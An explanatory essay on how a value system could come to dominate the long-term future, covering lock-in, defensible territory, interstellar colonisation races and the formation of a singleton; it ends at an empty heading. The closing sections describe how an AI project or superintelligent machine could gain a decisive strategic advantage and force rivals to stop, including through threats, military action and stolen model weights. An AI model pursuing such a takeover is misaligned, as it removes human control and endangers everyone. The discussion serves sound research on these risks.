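# Singletons, defensible territory and non-interference: how a value system could come to dominate the long-term future

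## What would it mean for a group's values to dominate the future?

Intelligent life could survive on Earth for millions of years and in space for perhaps trillions. Philosophers and economists who study this long-term future ask what its resources will be used for. The resources might be used for happy lives, for the worship of a god, or only for gathering more resources. A narrower question is under what conditions a group with a particular goal could gain and keep a large share of them.

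How much this question matters depends on how open the future is. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists several views: that humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years; that Darwinian pressure will drive life in space towards maximal reproductive fitness, whatever anyone now wants; that moral reflection will lead all intelligent beings to the same higher goal; and that their choices will remain unpredictable for ever. The paper's own view is that a civilisation could become stable in many different forms, and that early events would decide which. What any one group does to secure its values matters much only if something like this last view is right.

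A value system is a set of final goals, things wanted for their own sake, that guides how an agent or group uses its resources. A value-driven group gathers resources to use them for something other than further growth. A value system dominates a domain if it guides the use of most of the resources there for a very long time. A lasting minority share is called a holding. These definitions apply whether or not the values are good.

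How much a group gains from dominance depends heavily on the domain it controls. A forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, distinguishes control of Earth from control of the solar system and of the galaxy. The Sun makes up 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, so a group that dominated Earth while a rival took the Sun would gain very little.

Suppose three groups settle a region of ninety star systems, and each ends up with thirty. The welfare group wants its systems to support flourishing lives. The religious group wants to preserve a religious order, with its scriptures, offices and observances unchanged. The expanders are an expansion-only group, meaning that they want only to expand and use all their resources to do so. They have a value system too, but only the other two groups are value-driven. At the start, no group dominates.

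### Labour, values and the things valued

The labour that gathers a group's resources, the values that direct that labour, and the things that the group values are distinct. A group devoted to prayer therefore need not lose to a group devoted to building ships just because prayer doesn't produce ships.

In a medieval monastery, the same monks worked the fields, held the faith and said the prayers. These roles could be separated in the religious group's thirty systems, where machines that don't worship could do the mining and stand guard. The faith would still direct the work, and worship would still be its purpose. When the workers are separate from what the group values, what it values can be slow, frail and unproductive without making the work so. The machines could guard the worshippers without needing the air, food and free time that worshippers need.

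It is uncertain how far a group can separate them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a group can currently delegate such tasks only to people, whose aims often differ from the group's. They expect this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. But nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals intended for them. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve this problem, but they do not predict that anyone will solve it.

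Even with perfect delegation, the content of a group's values can put it at another disadvantage. If the religious order forbids machine labour, killing, or work on holy days, its labour is weaker than its rivals', however faithfully its workers obey.

Apart from such prohibitions, the three groups have reason to behave alike for a long time. *Why might the future be good?* argues that anyone who cares about the future, whatever their values, has an incentive to survive, acquire resources and resist predators. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values suit expansion better than others and should therefore be more common among the civilisations that expand most. These claims are compatible, because groups that share an incentive to gather resources may still differ in how well they gather them.

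### When can a group afford to stop competing?

The groups start to behave differently once the welfare group devotes star systems to flourishing lives while the expanders keep using theirs to build warships. A group can therefore devote resources to its values over the long run only if nobody can take those resources when it stops competing, and the rest of the argument depends on this condition.

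Suppose that no empty systems remain, that each group has the same income, and that an attacker must spend *k* times as much as the defender to win. If the expanders put their whole income into attack, the welfare group can keep its systems by spending a little over 1/*k* of its income on defence. If *k* is 1, defence takes everything the group has, and it survives only by living much as the expanders do. If *k* is 10, defence takes about a tenth, and the rest can go to flourishing lives. If the expanders conquered the religious group first, they would have two incomes to attack with, and the welfare group would need to spend about a fifth of its income on defence, with *k* still at 10.

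The calculation leaves out surprise, alliances and the damage war does to what is being fought over. It also describes a single moment, while the claim is about the long run. A group that is safe for a million years may still lose everything if it is defenceless for the next thousand.

Some groups could get around the condition by using their resources quickly. The welfare group could turn its systems into flourishing lives as fast as possible, leaving the conquerors little to take. Whether that would satisfy the group depends on whether it cares when the lives occur. The religious group can't do this, because it wants its order to last.

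Security is not sufficient either, because the religious group's descendants might stop believing even if nobody ever takes a system from them. This would be an example of value drift, which is unintended change in the goals that an agent or institution pursues.

Two conditions could give the welfare group the security it needs. The first is a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). If a singleton governed all ninety systems and forbade conquest, the welfare group could do without a fleet, but it would depend on the singleton's continued willingness to leave it alone.

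The other condition is that a group's holdings are defensible (a large *k* in the sum above) or that others recognise them as its property. A setting is defence-dominant when preventing conquest takes far fewer resources than achieving it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if the world stays defence-dominant, the initial distribution of resources could persist indefinitely. If so, how the three groups came to have thirty systems each would matter a great deal.

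A householder can keep her house without outspending every burglar in the city, because others recognise it as hers under a property regime. This is a set of rules on who controls which resources, together with whatever makes others respect those rules, such as courts, police or the prospect of retaliation. It is hard to know whether anything could play the same role among star systems without a singleton backing it. The householder example doesn't answer that question, because she has a state backing her claim.

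Promises play a secondary role in a group's security. A non-interference commitment is a promise not to attack, seize or reshape what another group holds, whatever that group does there, within stated limits. If the welfare group and the religious group trusted each other's promises, each could arm only against the expanders. But a group that later grows stronger may have reason to break its word, and the other side may foresee this and refuse the deal. Forethought suggests that countries might one day overcome this commitment problem by building a treaty into the AI systems that run their armies and police, provided that each side could verify the other's systems. A promise backed in this way would add to a group's security, but an unbacked one would not.

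### Dominating without ruling everyone

A group can rule the world without its values dominating, and the reverse is also possible. A singleton, as Bostrom describes it, could contain a great variety of agents who pursue their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does. Under such a government, the ninety systems would have one highest authority but possibly no dominant value system.

Now suppose there is no such government, and the religious group acquires another thirty systems by trade and can defend all sixty. Its values direct two thirds of the region's resources, so it dominates the region by the definition above, even though it rules nobody outside its own territory.

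A group's values may also come to dominate without anyone intending it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, objects that the book mixes up two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent deviation, or many separate parties might compete until the fittest values were the most common. If the expanders filled the region through competition, they would need no central ruler, and different bands of them might well be at war with one another.

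How much a group loses by controlling only part of the region depends on what it wants. If the welfare group counts every flourishing life equally, a secure third of the region is worth about a third of the whole. A religious group that wants its order to survive somewhere might be nearly as content with one safe system as with all ninety, but one that wants no one anywhere to worship falsely would need all of them. Only groups of this last kind need to rule everyone, and the other groups have the most to fear from them.

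### Lock-in

Dominance concerns who directs the resources, while the related term lock-in concerns which long-run outcomes are still likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the future as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability.

The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. By this standard, human extinction is a lock-in event. So is a case in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though nobody rules.

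The three authors worry most about what they call global value lock-in. Before a lock-in, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The authors do not require a lock-in to be permanent, so one that lasted a billion years, until the civilisation met aliens, would count.

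In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. If the religious group appoints guardians designed never to want to alter the liturgy, they are able to change it tomorrow, but they never will. The definition in terms of probability avoids this problem. Those who proposed it concede, however, that it does not distinguish a group that rashly fixes its first idea of a good society from one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

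Forethought uses the same definition and notes that it has no sharp boundary, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". A locked-in feature can also change over time. If one country rather than another became the world's leading power, its government might change many times afterwards, but the early outcome could still shape what came later.

Lock-in and dominance can therefore occur separately. If all three groups' defences became impregnable tomorrow, the division into thirds would be locked in, but no group would dominate. If a dictator who was undecided about religion seized all ninety systems, one person would control everything, but it would still be open which value system would dominate.

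### What kind of evidence is there?

The scenarios are conditional and untested. Nobody has settled another star system, and no human institution has lasted a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they argue mostly about what is feasible, not what is likely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, though they claim robust support only for a probability of at least 20 per cent. These are considered judgements that cannot be checked against past cases.

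Some of the evidence comes from models. The arithmetic about attack and defence is a very small model. Bostrom cites a larger one, by the economist Robin Hanson, of a race to colonise space in which the racers use up the resources they are competing for unless a singleton prevents it. Such models are only as good as their assumptions about speeds and the resources required, and nobody has measured the resources that interstellar war and settlement would require.

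On a much shorter timescale, the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, are a fair example of a group that could not defend what it held. According to Forethought, the crusade that Pope Innocent III began against them in 1209 killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* describes all of history as a contest of this sort, in which nations, religions and firms survive by making later ones resemble them. The essay is pessimistic about long-range planning, because projects that cost over a billion dollars make up about 8% of world production and usually run late, go over budget and cost more than they are worth. Religious and ideological proselytising is a fairly clear exception, where groups do seem to use resources now to gain influence later.

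This record should lower confidence in any thousand-year plan. It is less direct evidence about what future technology would allow, because many past regimes fell when their rulers died or their soldiers changed sides, and a regime staffed by reliable machines might avoid both problems.

Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond it. If that is right, a lack of energy would not stop a group from settling a large region. The calculation does not cover whether the craft would work on arrival, or whether a group that got there first could hold the territory.

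## Do groups that spend on their values lose to groups that only expand?

If probes take few resources to build, several groups may set out for the same stars. The welfare group stops building probes in any star system it uses for flourishing lives, while the expanders keep building them in every system they own. The expanders' share should therefore grow each year, until almost nothing is left for anyone who wanted resources for something other than expansion.

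Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that anyone cares about. Such futures would contradict the common assumption that evolution tends towards richer and more worthwhile forms of life. In one of them, the fittest beings do nothing but work. Play, art and friendship may have helped human ancestors to survive, but nothing guarantees they will help in future, and a being that gives them up has more time to copy itself. Bostrom concluded that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits bring success.

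Nobody has to attack anybody for this argument to work. A small difference in growth is enough, if it lasts.

### A small handicap, compounded

Suppose that the welfare group and the expanders start with equal resources, and that spending on flourishing lives makes the welfare group grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly. After *t* years, its share of what the two groups own is roughly

share = 1 / (1 + e^(0.001*t*)).

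The welfare group's share falls to 47.5 per cent after a century, 27 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.005 per cent, or about one part in 22,000, after 10,000. If the group grows by 1 per cent a year, it still ends up vastly richer than it began.

But growth at these rates cannot last that long. At 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, resources multiply by about 10^43, and in that time even light crosses only about a tenth of the Milky Way. When growth stops, the welfare group's share stops falling. If both groups stop growing after a century, its share falls by only two and a half percentage points. To finish with at least 40 per cent, the welfare group can grow at most about 0.04 percentage points a year more slowly than the other group if growth lasts 1,000 years, and about 0.004 if it lasts 10,000.

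A group that knows roughly when growth will end can do even better by growing as fast as the expanders until then and spending on its values only afterwards.

Once the groups have used up nearby resources, they can grow only by reaching new stars before anyone else does. From then on, the handicap that matters is being slower to reach those stars.

### The race to empty stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled this race. A "seed", meaning a craft able to found a colony, lands at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows for a while, then spends its resources launching new seeds towards oases farther out. Dust and cosmic rays destroy most of them on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land at one gets it, and Hanson ignores any differences in how hard it is to defend an oasis against later arrivals.

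The number of surviving seeds that a colony sends out is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony has to spend at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Suppose that G is 1,000 at the front of the wave. Colonists there have growth to spare, and one lineage could trade some of it for speed by launching sooner or building faster, dearer seeds. It would found fewer colonies, but it would pull ahead, and its descendants would then be the front. They could make the same trade in their turn. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1, so that out of all the seeds launched from an oasis, one on average founds a new colony. The front then moves at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain.

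Colonists in that position would devote almost any amount of resources to building a better seed. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed with half the loss rate per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so it is worth a million plain ones.

Hanson assumes that colonists want different things, or that their wants change over time, and that each colony acts on its own. Colonists who use their resources on other things fall behind, so those left at the front are the ones who put everything into staying there, whether or not they value speed itself. They can still take time to grow at each oasis, because early growth lets them send more seeds later. If seeds face the same risk in every light-year, colonists at the front do best to wait until local growth begins to slow.

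We can use made-up numbers in the model to estimate how much the welfare group's values slow its expansion. If the group spends 1 per cent of each colony's resources on flourishing lives before launching, it must wait for growth to make up the loss before it can send as many seeds as its rivals. If the colony is still growing by 10 per cent a year, the wait is about a tenth of a year. If a generation, from one landing to the next, takes 1,000 years, the group's front moves slower by one part in 10,000. If the two groups' home stars are 10 light-years apart, the welfare group will still arrive first on its own side of space for about 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Beyond that distance, the expanders arrive first everywhere.

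So a group that spends as it goes can do tolerably well in one galaxy and still lose nearly all the others.

Hanson wrote partly against some astronomers who had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of reasoning. Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilisations that replaced material growth with other goals would survive the limits of their home systems, so the galaxy would fill with ethical and spiritual ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could colonise much. These arguments are weak because they require every expansionist civilisation to fail, since a single survivor could fill the galaxy. Sagan and Newman's argument also required every state and every individual within a civilisation to adapt peacefully.

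The outlook in Hanson's model is less bleak behind the front, where most of the colonised volume eventually lies. With each generation, colonies that have dropped back care less about being near the leading edge and stay longer at each oasis. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind and predicts large quiet regions that still contain vast unused resources. A patient group might prosper in such regions.

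The model's results hold only once colonisation has gone on long enough for selection to finish, and the model doesn't show whether that would ever happen. Hanson also treats space as uniform and leaves out the overall evolution of the universe.

### Racing first and spending later

The welfare group can race exactly as the expanders do until somebody has claimed the most distant reachable galaxies, and only then turn to creating flourishing lives. Its handicap in the race is then the added weight of carrying the instruction to make that switch.

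That weight is tiny compared with what a self-replicating probe must already carry. Its programs, star maps and large technical library might take up perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and an added instruction about what to do at the end might increase this by one part in a billion. The data store is a small part of a craft that also needs engines, fuel, shielding and the means to build a factory, so the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the welfare group would fall 0.01 light-years (less than four light-days) behind the expanders. Uneven spacing between stars, a collision with a meteorite or radiation from a supernova would make a bigger difference.

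The instruction could tell the probe to obey later orders, which would travel out behind the front, so it need not describe a flourishing life in detail. The group could then take its time deciding what it wants, using resources at home that no longer affect the race.

The reachable universe is too small for selection to act on so slight a handicap. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, and probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. With home stars 10 light-years apart, a handicap of one part in a trillion would take about 10 trillion light-years to cancel the welfare group's lead on its own side, a thousand times farther than the 10-billion-light-year journey. If unclaimed stars went on forever in all directions, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond, even with so small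 an advantage.

To keep up in the race, the welfare group may still have to copy some very wasteful behaviour, such as taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a minute chance of reaching the front, or turning clusters of galaxies into telescopes that help the leading probes find a slightly faster route. Early on, it would have good reason to do so, because every gain in speed wins many later colonies. That reason weakens as the reachable universe fills up and fewer colonies are left to win. The group would have no reason to burn the last systems on the route, because there are no colonies to reach beyond them.

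Geometry also favors groups that spend on their values, because if stars are spread evenly, the first half of the distance a group expands contains only an eighth of the volume. A group that used up everything it reached in that half, and nothing afterwards, would keep seven eighths of its systems.

The plan requires a degree of patience that human institutions are not known for. The group must control a fair share of the front from the start, then compete as hard as anyone for billions of years while leaving almost all of its wealth unspent. Self-control may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person, but the people who launch the probe must first be willing to wait. The religious group can't suspend its services for 10 billion years and then resume them. It could, however, keep up worship in its home systems while its probes raced, because those systems fall behind the front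 early and soon add little to the front's speed.

A plan of this kind also requires the goals to survive the journey. Digital records can be checked against spare copies and corrected, so random copying errors should be far rarer than mutations in living things, but these checks may not prevent deliberate changes of mind.

The assumption most open to doubt is that a group can defend the territory it has captured. The welfare group can safely stop competing only if attacking takes far more resources than defending. Expanding first therefore keeps a value-driven group from falling behind in the race for territory, but doesn't stop others from seizing what it holds.

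### When can one group copy another?

The argument for racing first is an instance of the strategy-stealing assumption, which claims that a group with any final goal can copy the competitive strategy of any other group, and so suffers no inherent disadvantage. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that in certain games the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could copy the winning strategy and use it first. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, brought the term into debates about AI in 2019. In a standard example, people who want the greatest total happiness compete with an artificial agent that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources, fight and bargain in the same way, and they differ only in what they do with what they gain.

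Competition can still do harm under this assumption. If the welfare group and the religious group race each other to the stars and burn half their systems on the way, both end up with less than if they had gone slowly. An arms race between them has the same effect. Neither group's values have put it at a disadvantage, and both would prefer an agreement to stop if each could trust the other to keep it.

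But an agreement has little to offer expanders that burn star systems because they want speed for its own sake, since they have no use for the systems it would save. Expanders that wanted speed only as a means to the largest possible territory would have something to bargain for. Agreement can prevent waste when both groups would rather keep the resources, but it can't help a group that loses because of what it wants unless the winner also wants to agree.

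So the assumption depends on whether some values put a group at a competitive disadvantage. The clearest examples are moral constraints, such as a religious ban on killing or on machine labour. The most competitive way to run a society may also involve suffering or tyranny. The welfare group could copy such a society, but it would then create what it exists to prevent, and would have to count that harm against whatever it won. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century or so, which is somewhat reassuring, but a century is a small sample, and people have tried only a few of the possible ways of organising a society.

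What a group has to protect can also handicap it. Rivals can threaten frail biological people, whereas expanders may own nothing they would mind losing. In the earlier calculation of attack and defence, having such people to protect lowers *k*. If *k* falls from 10 to 5, the group has to spend a fifth of its income on defence instead of a tenth.

Preventing value drift also takes resources. To keep its faith for a million years, the religious group must check each new generation of guardians against the last, and may have to refuse a better design until it understands how the design would behave. Expanders who care about expansion in the distant future have the same problem, since their descendants might stop valuing it. A population in which nobody cares what its successors want can skip these precautions. Some of its lineages will turn away from growth and fall behind, but others will not,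 so selection keeps the population expanding even though nobody works to prevent drift.

A group that stops to ask what a flourishing life is, or whether its methods cause suffering, may also lose time. A rival that never asks can launch first, even if that rival would regret its choices on reflection. Some values are also harder to spread by persuasion than others.

In the remaining case, copying the expanders destroys what the group wants. Suppose that burning up each system at once, instead of keeping most of it for later, makes the next probes 1 per cent faster, and the expanders do this everywhere. If the welfare group refuses, and again starts 10 light-years away, it ends up with a sphere about 500 light-years in radius and the expanders take the rest. If it copies them, it keeps pace but has only the systems it didn't need to burn. The speed of light limits how much anyone can gain,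 but if a group's probes already average 99.9 per cent of light speed, a rival whose probes are just 0.1 per cent faster can still overtake them on every side within 10,000 light-years. Nobody knows whether much would be left at the end. That depends on how much speed a group can gain by burning a system, and for how long the gain remains worth the loss.

Despite these many handicaps, a group with decent values does not necessarily lose. A cruel group may have taboos and dependants of its own. The strategy-stealing assumption is plainly false across all conceivable goals, because for almost any group one can invent a rival without its particular weakness. But the welfare group suffers only if such a rival exists and is strong.

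It is unclear whether anyone would create the expanders. Sending out the first probes may take an enormous effort, and a machine that will only copy itself is an odd cause to rally people around. Probes that will later defend their makers, send back knowledge or build something people want have more obvious backers. On the other hand, a machine that only copies itself is simpler to design than one that must also preserve a goal for billions of years. Expanders could also arise without anyone creating them on purpose. A group may start by wanting growth as a means to worship or welfare, and members who come to want growth for itself may do slightly better than the others at each step. The group would then gradually come to hold the expanders' values without anyone choosing them.

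### Societies that fight for land

The race to empty stars leaves out conquest, which Levine and Modica (2013) put at the centre of a model of human societies in *Anti-Malthus*. They challenged the idea, associated with Thomas Malthus, that population grows until most people live on the edge of starvation, by asking what would happen if societies lived side by side and took land from one another.

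Levine and Modica model a world of many identical plots. The people on each plot settle into an arrangement that no single person gains by breaking, and plots with compatible arrangements join to form a society. A society's strength is the total its plots contribute to state power. In each period some society may lose a plot through conquest, conversion or collapse, and the weaker a society is relative to a rival that wants to expand, the more likely the loss. Levine and Modica then work out which states the system spends most of its time in when chance disruptions become very rare.

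If there are enough plots, the strongest society that is both internally stable and inclined to expand holds all of them almost all the time. A society that isn't inclined to expand doesn't last, however strong it is, because it loses land a little at a time and never takes any back.

A society's strength comes from what Levine and Modica call free resources, the output left after it has covered subsistence, incentives to keep people producing, and other claims such as transfers and elite consumption. Suppose a plot with *z* people produces 20√*z* units, and each person needs one unit to survive. With 400 people, the plot produces 400 units, all needed for survival, so a society at subsistence has no surplus and loses. One person would be much richer but would leave a surplus of only 19 units. The surplus is largest with 100 people, who produce 200 units and need 100, so a society with that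 population on each plot would defeat both the more crowded society and the one that is richer per person.

To prevail, a society must also spend its surplus on military strength. Levine and Modica imagine people who enjoy jewellery but not swords, and who can take their surplus as either. Over the long run, the society with the swords prevails. A monarchy that spends what it extracts from its subjects on armies has better prospects than one that extracts just as much and spends it on palaces. Levine and Modica also discuss an argument by Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi that farming spread because dense farming societies overran hunter-gatherers, even though the farmers had worse lives.

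For the welfare group, flourishing lives count as jewellery, but the result is milder than it looks. Competition doesn't eliminate whatever people must receive in order to work well, because that is a cost of production. A society that denied its workers every pleasure might lose to one that didn't. Levine and Modica also count jewellery as part of state power if a society can quickly turn it into swords in wartime. Their idea of expansion includes missionaries and trade as well as armies, so the religious group may count as expansionary if it sends out preachers, even if it doesn't want to conquer anyone.

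Groups that want to be left alone fare badly in the model mainly because of two assumptions. The first is that an expansionary society at least as strong as its neighbour always has an appreciable chance of taking land from it. This rules out a strong advantage for defence, and Levine and Modica say that it prevents several expansionary societies from coexisting for long. The assumption would fail if an attacker needed ten times the defender's resources. The second is that societies either disrupt their neighbours or never do. A group that sought no new territory but always fought to recover what it had lost would fit neither category, and it might last much longer than the model's peaceful societies do.

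The model's "long run" can be extremely long. The system never settles permanently, but it stays in one state until a run of bad luck dislodges it, which takes longer when shocks are rarer. A peaceful society with good defences might therefore last longer than the stars even if it loses in the model's long run.

Levine and Modica say their strongest assumption is that a single number measures a society's strength. Real competitors often can't be ranked this way. A shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land, and one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. There may then be no strongest society, and one that spends on its values may survive because its particular rivals are badly placed to exploit it.

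### Could competition produce values of its own?

Competition can threaten what people value, but it also shaped human values. Human beings evolved affection, curiosity, play and a sense of fairness under harsh competition for food and mates, which suggests that competition does not always eliminate such traits.

Competition also doesn't always end in uniformity. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers little variety, yet they take many forms. A creature has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. When one type becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Groups that only expand might lose their advantage in the same way, since every rival would have reason to develop defences against the most common attacker.

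Cooperation is also a good way to compete. Individuals who form a group can overpower those who fight alone, but the group lasts only if it can detect and punish members who cheat. On this account, affection holds allies together, anger deters cheats, and later members learn the group's rules through ideals such as honour and justice. A society of competing AI systems might develop something similar. They might remember every past dealing, inspect one another's workings and share their thoughts directly, which would make cheating harder and cooperation more rewarding.

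The argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Cooperation benefits parties that have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, will meet again and remember their past dealings. Humans cooperate with each other but have treated most other animals very differently. If the expanders became far stronger than the welfare group, they would no longer need its cooperation.

Valuing a friend is different from finding friendship useful. A firm can keep its contracts and guard its reputation without caring for anyone, and it will drop a partner as soon as the partnership stops being profitable. Sophisticated competitors might cooperate in the same way, recalculating at each step whether cooperation still benefits them. Their civilisation would look orderly from outside, but it might contain nothing that the welfare group would recognise as affection. Human feelings were one solution to the problem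 of living in groups, but they may not be the best solution, or the one that a different kind of mind would find.

The less specific a group's values are, the more comfort it can take from this. If any sufficiently capable mind that models itself is conscious, expanders able to travel between galaxies might well be conscious, and some might even enjoy their lives. The welfare group could then find some value in a region it had lost, though competition might just as easily fill the region with misery. The religious group has no such hope, because competing expanders may develop trust and fair dealing again, but they won't arrive at its particular liturgy.

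A group that doesn't want selection to decide the outcome has to limit the competition. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the future mix of "personalities", meaning strategies, goals and habits, depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales living things compete with little coordination, which is why biologists can reason so confidently from selection. Descendants who coordinated on a larger scale could stop expansion-only groups from arising, or contain them while they were still small. Any authority able to do that could also suppress groups that threaten nobody.

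## How could a singleton form?

A government that limits competition within its own borders still competes with other governments. If its rivals put growth first, they pull ahead, and selection resumes between governments. This is why *The Future of Human Evolution* calls for a singleton, which has no outside competitors.

According to Bostrom, a singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world parliament that could neither stop a member state from building a rival army nor raise taxes would lack both powers.

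Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart. A singleton may not need a government, since Bostrom would also count all advanced cultures as a single agency if they came to hold basically the same values. A moral code could also serve as a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people followed the code and could detect cheats, outsiders would gain by joining, and the code might spread until it coordinated the whole of society.

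A singleton also doesn't have to manage everything. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and do little else, in which case the inhabitants would hardly notice it day to day.

Whether something counts as a singleton depends on who can reach it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. But many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

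### Does history point towards a singleton?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. He argues for it partly by extrapolating from history, in which bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international institutions.

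The trend towards larger political units is real, but it is weak evidence that a world government will form. Every larger unit so far has had neighbours, and fear of neighbours is one reason people put up with a large state's taxes and armies. A world government would have no neighbours to fear. The trend has also reversed at times. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The international institutions at the end of Bostrom's list have neither of a singleton's two powers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, points out that a handful of advanced nations, never just one, carved up most of the world and kept each other in check.

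The hypothesis also covers settlers who leave Earth. If independent colonies already existed, uniting the planet would not be enough, so political units would have to grow faster than the territory they need to cover.

Bostrom's other arguments are better because they give a reason for the last step. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence could make central control easier, though he notes that cryptography could make it harder. Support for a singleton might also grow as people came to see arms races and races to colonise space as problems that only a singleton could solve. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But even after wars that killed tens of millions of people, neither body could overrule a great power, so a strong need for coordination doesn't guarantee an institution that can provide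 it.

### A decisive lead in technology

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a group could form a singleton without anyone else's consent, by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which means technology and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises how an AI project might get one. In some past technology races, the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next competitor. If progress in AI suddenly accelerates, perhaps because AI systems start to do the research, a lead of the same length becomes a much larger gap in ability. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

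The leader must then use its advantage before the others catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the leader could use threats or military action to force all other AI programmes to stop, and so make its dominance permanent.

Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, doubts that any small group could get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread, because their inventors gain more by selling them widely. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. One commenter replied that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies able to stop it.

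Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's expectation that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but argues that a decisive advantage is still possible. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, which a secretive project might be able to keep. He puts the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more, though he describes his argument as one by analogy and is not very confident in it.

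A project can pull further ahead of each rival even if the rivals together invent faster, as long as no project shares its discoveries. Suppose that one project makes 12 discoveries a year, ten others make 10 each, and all of them keep their discoveries secret. After five years the leader has 60 and each rival has 50, even though the rivals have made 500 in total. But if two rivals pool their work, and they haven't duplicated each other's discoveries, they have 100 and the leader is behind.

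Kokotajlo thinks such pooling would be difficult, because AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. That reason looks weaker than it did in 2019. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. Allies may find software easier to share than talented researchers. Kokotajlo also points out that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could gain the decisive advantage itself. Balancing against the leader would then change who formed the singleton without preventing one.

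Rivals could also steal the leader's work or attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that current cybersecurity can't prevent states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned. A skilled enough rival could use the stolen weights to catch up. A state that expected to be left behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes.

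Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether states would attack a rival over its AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving at a runaway pace.

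Nuclear weapons could also prevent the last step. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to find its submarines and mobile launchers or build a nearly perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the rival's countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

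The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not form a singleton. Commenters on Grace's summary disagree about whether it could have. One thinks the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities faster than the Soviet Union could recover, while another points out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A government may refuse to use a decisive advantage because it has moral objections or because the attempt might fail. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a superintelligent machine to be less reluctant than a human group.

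### Outgrowing everyone else

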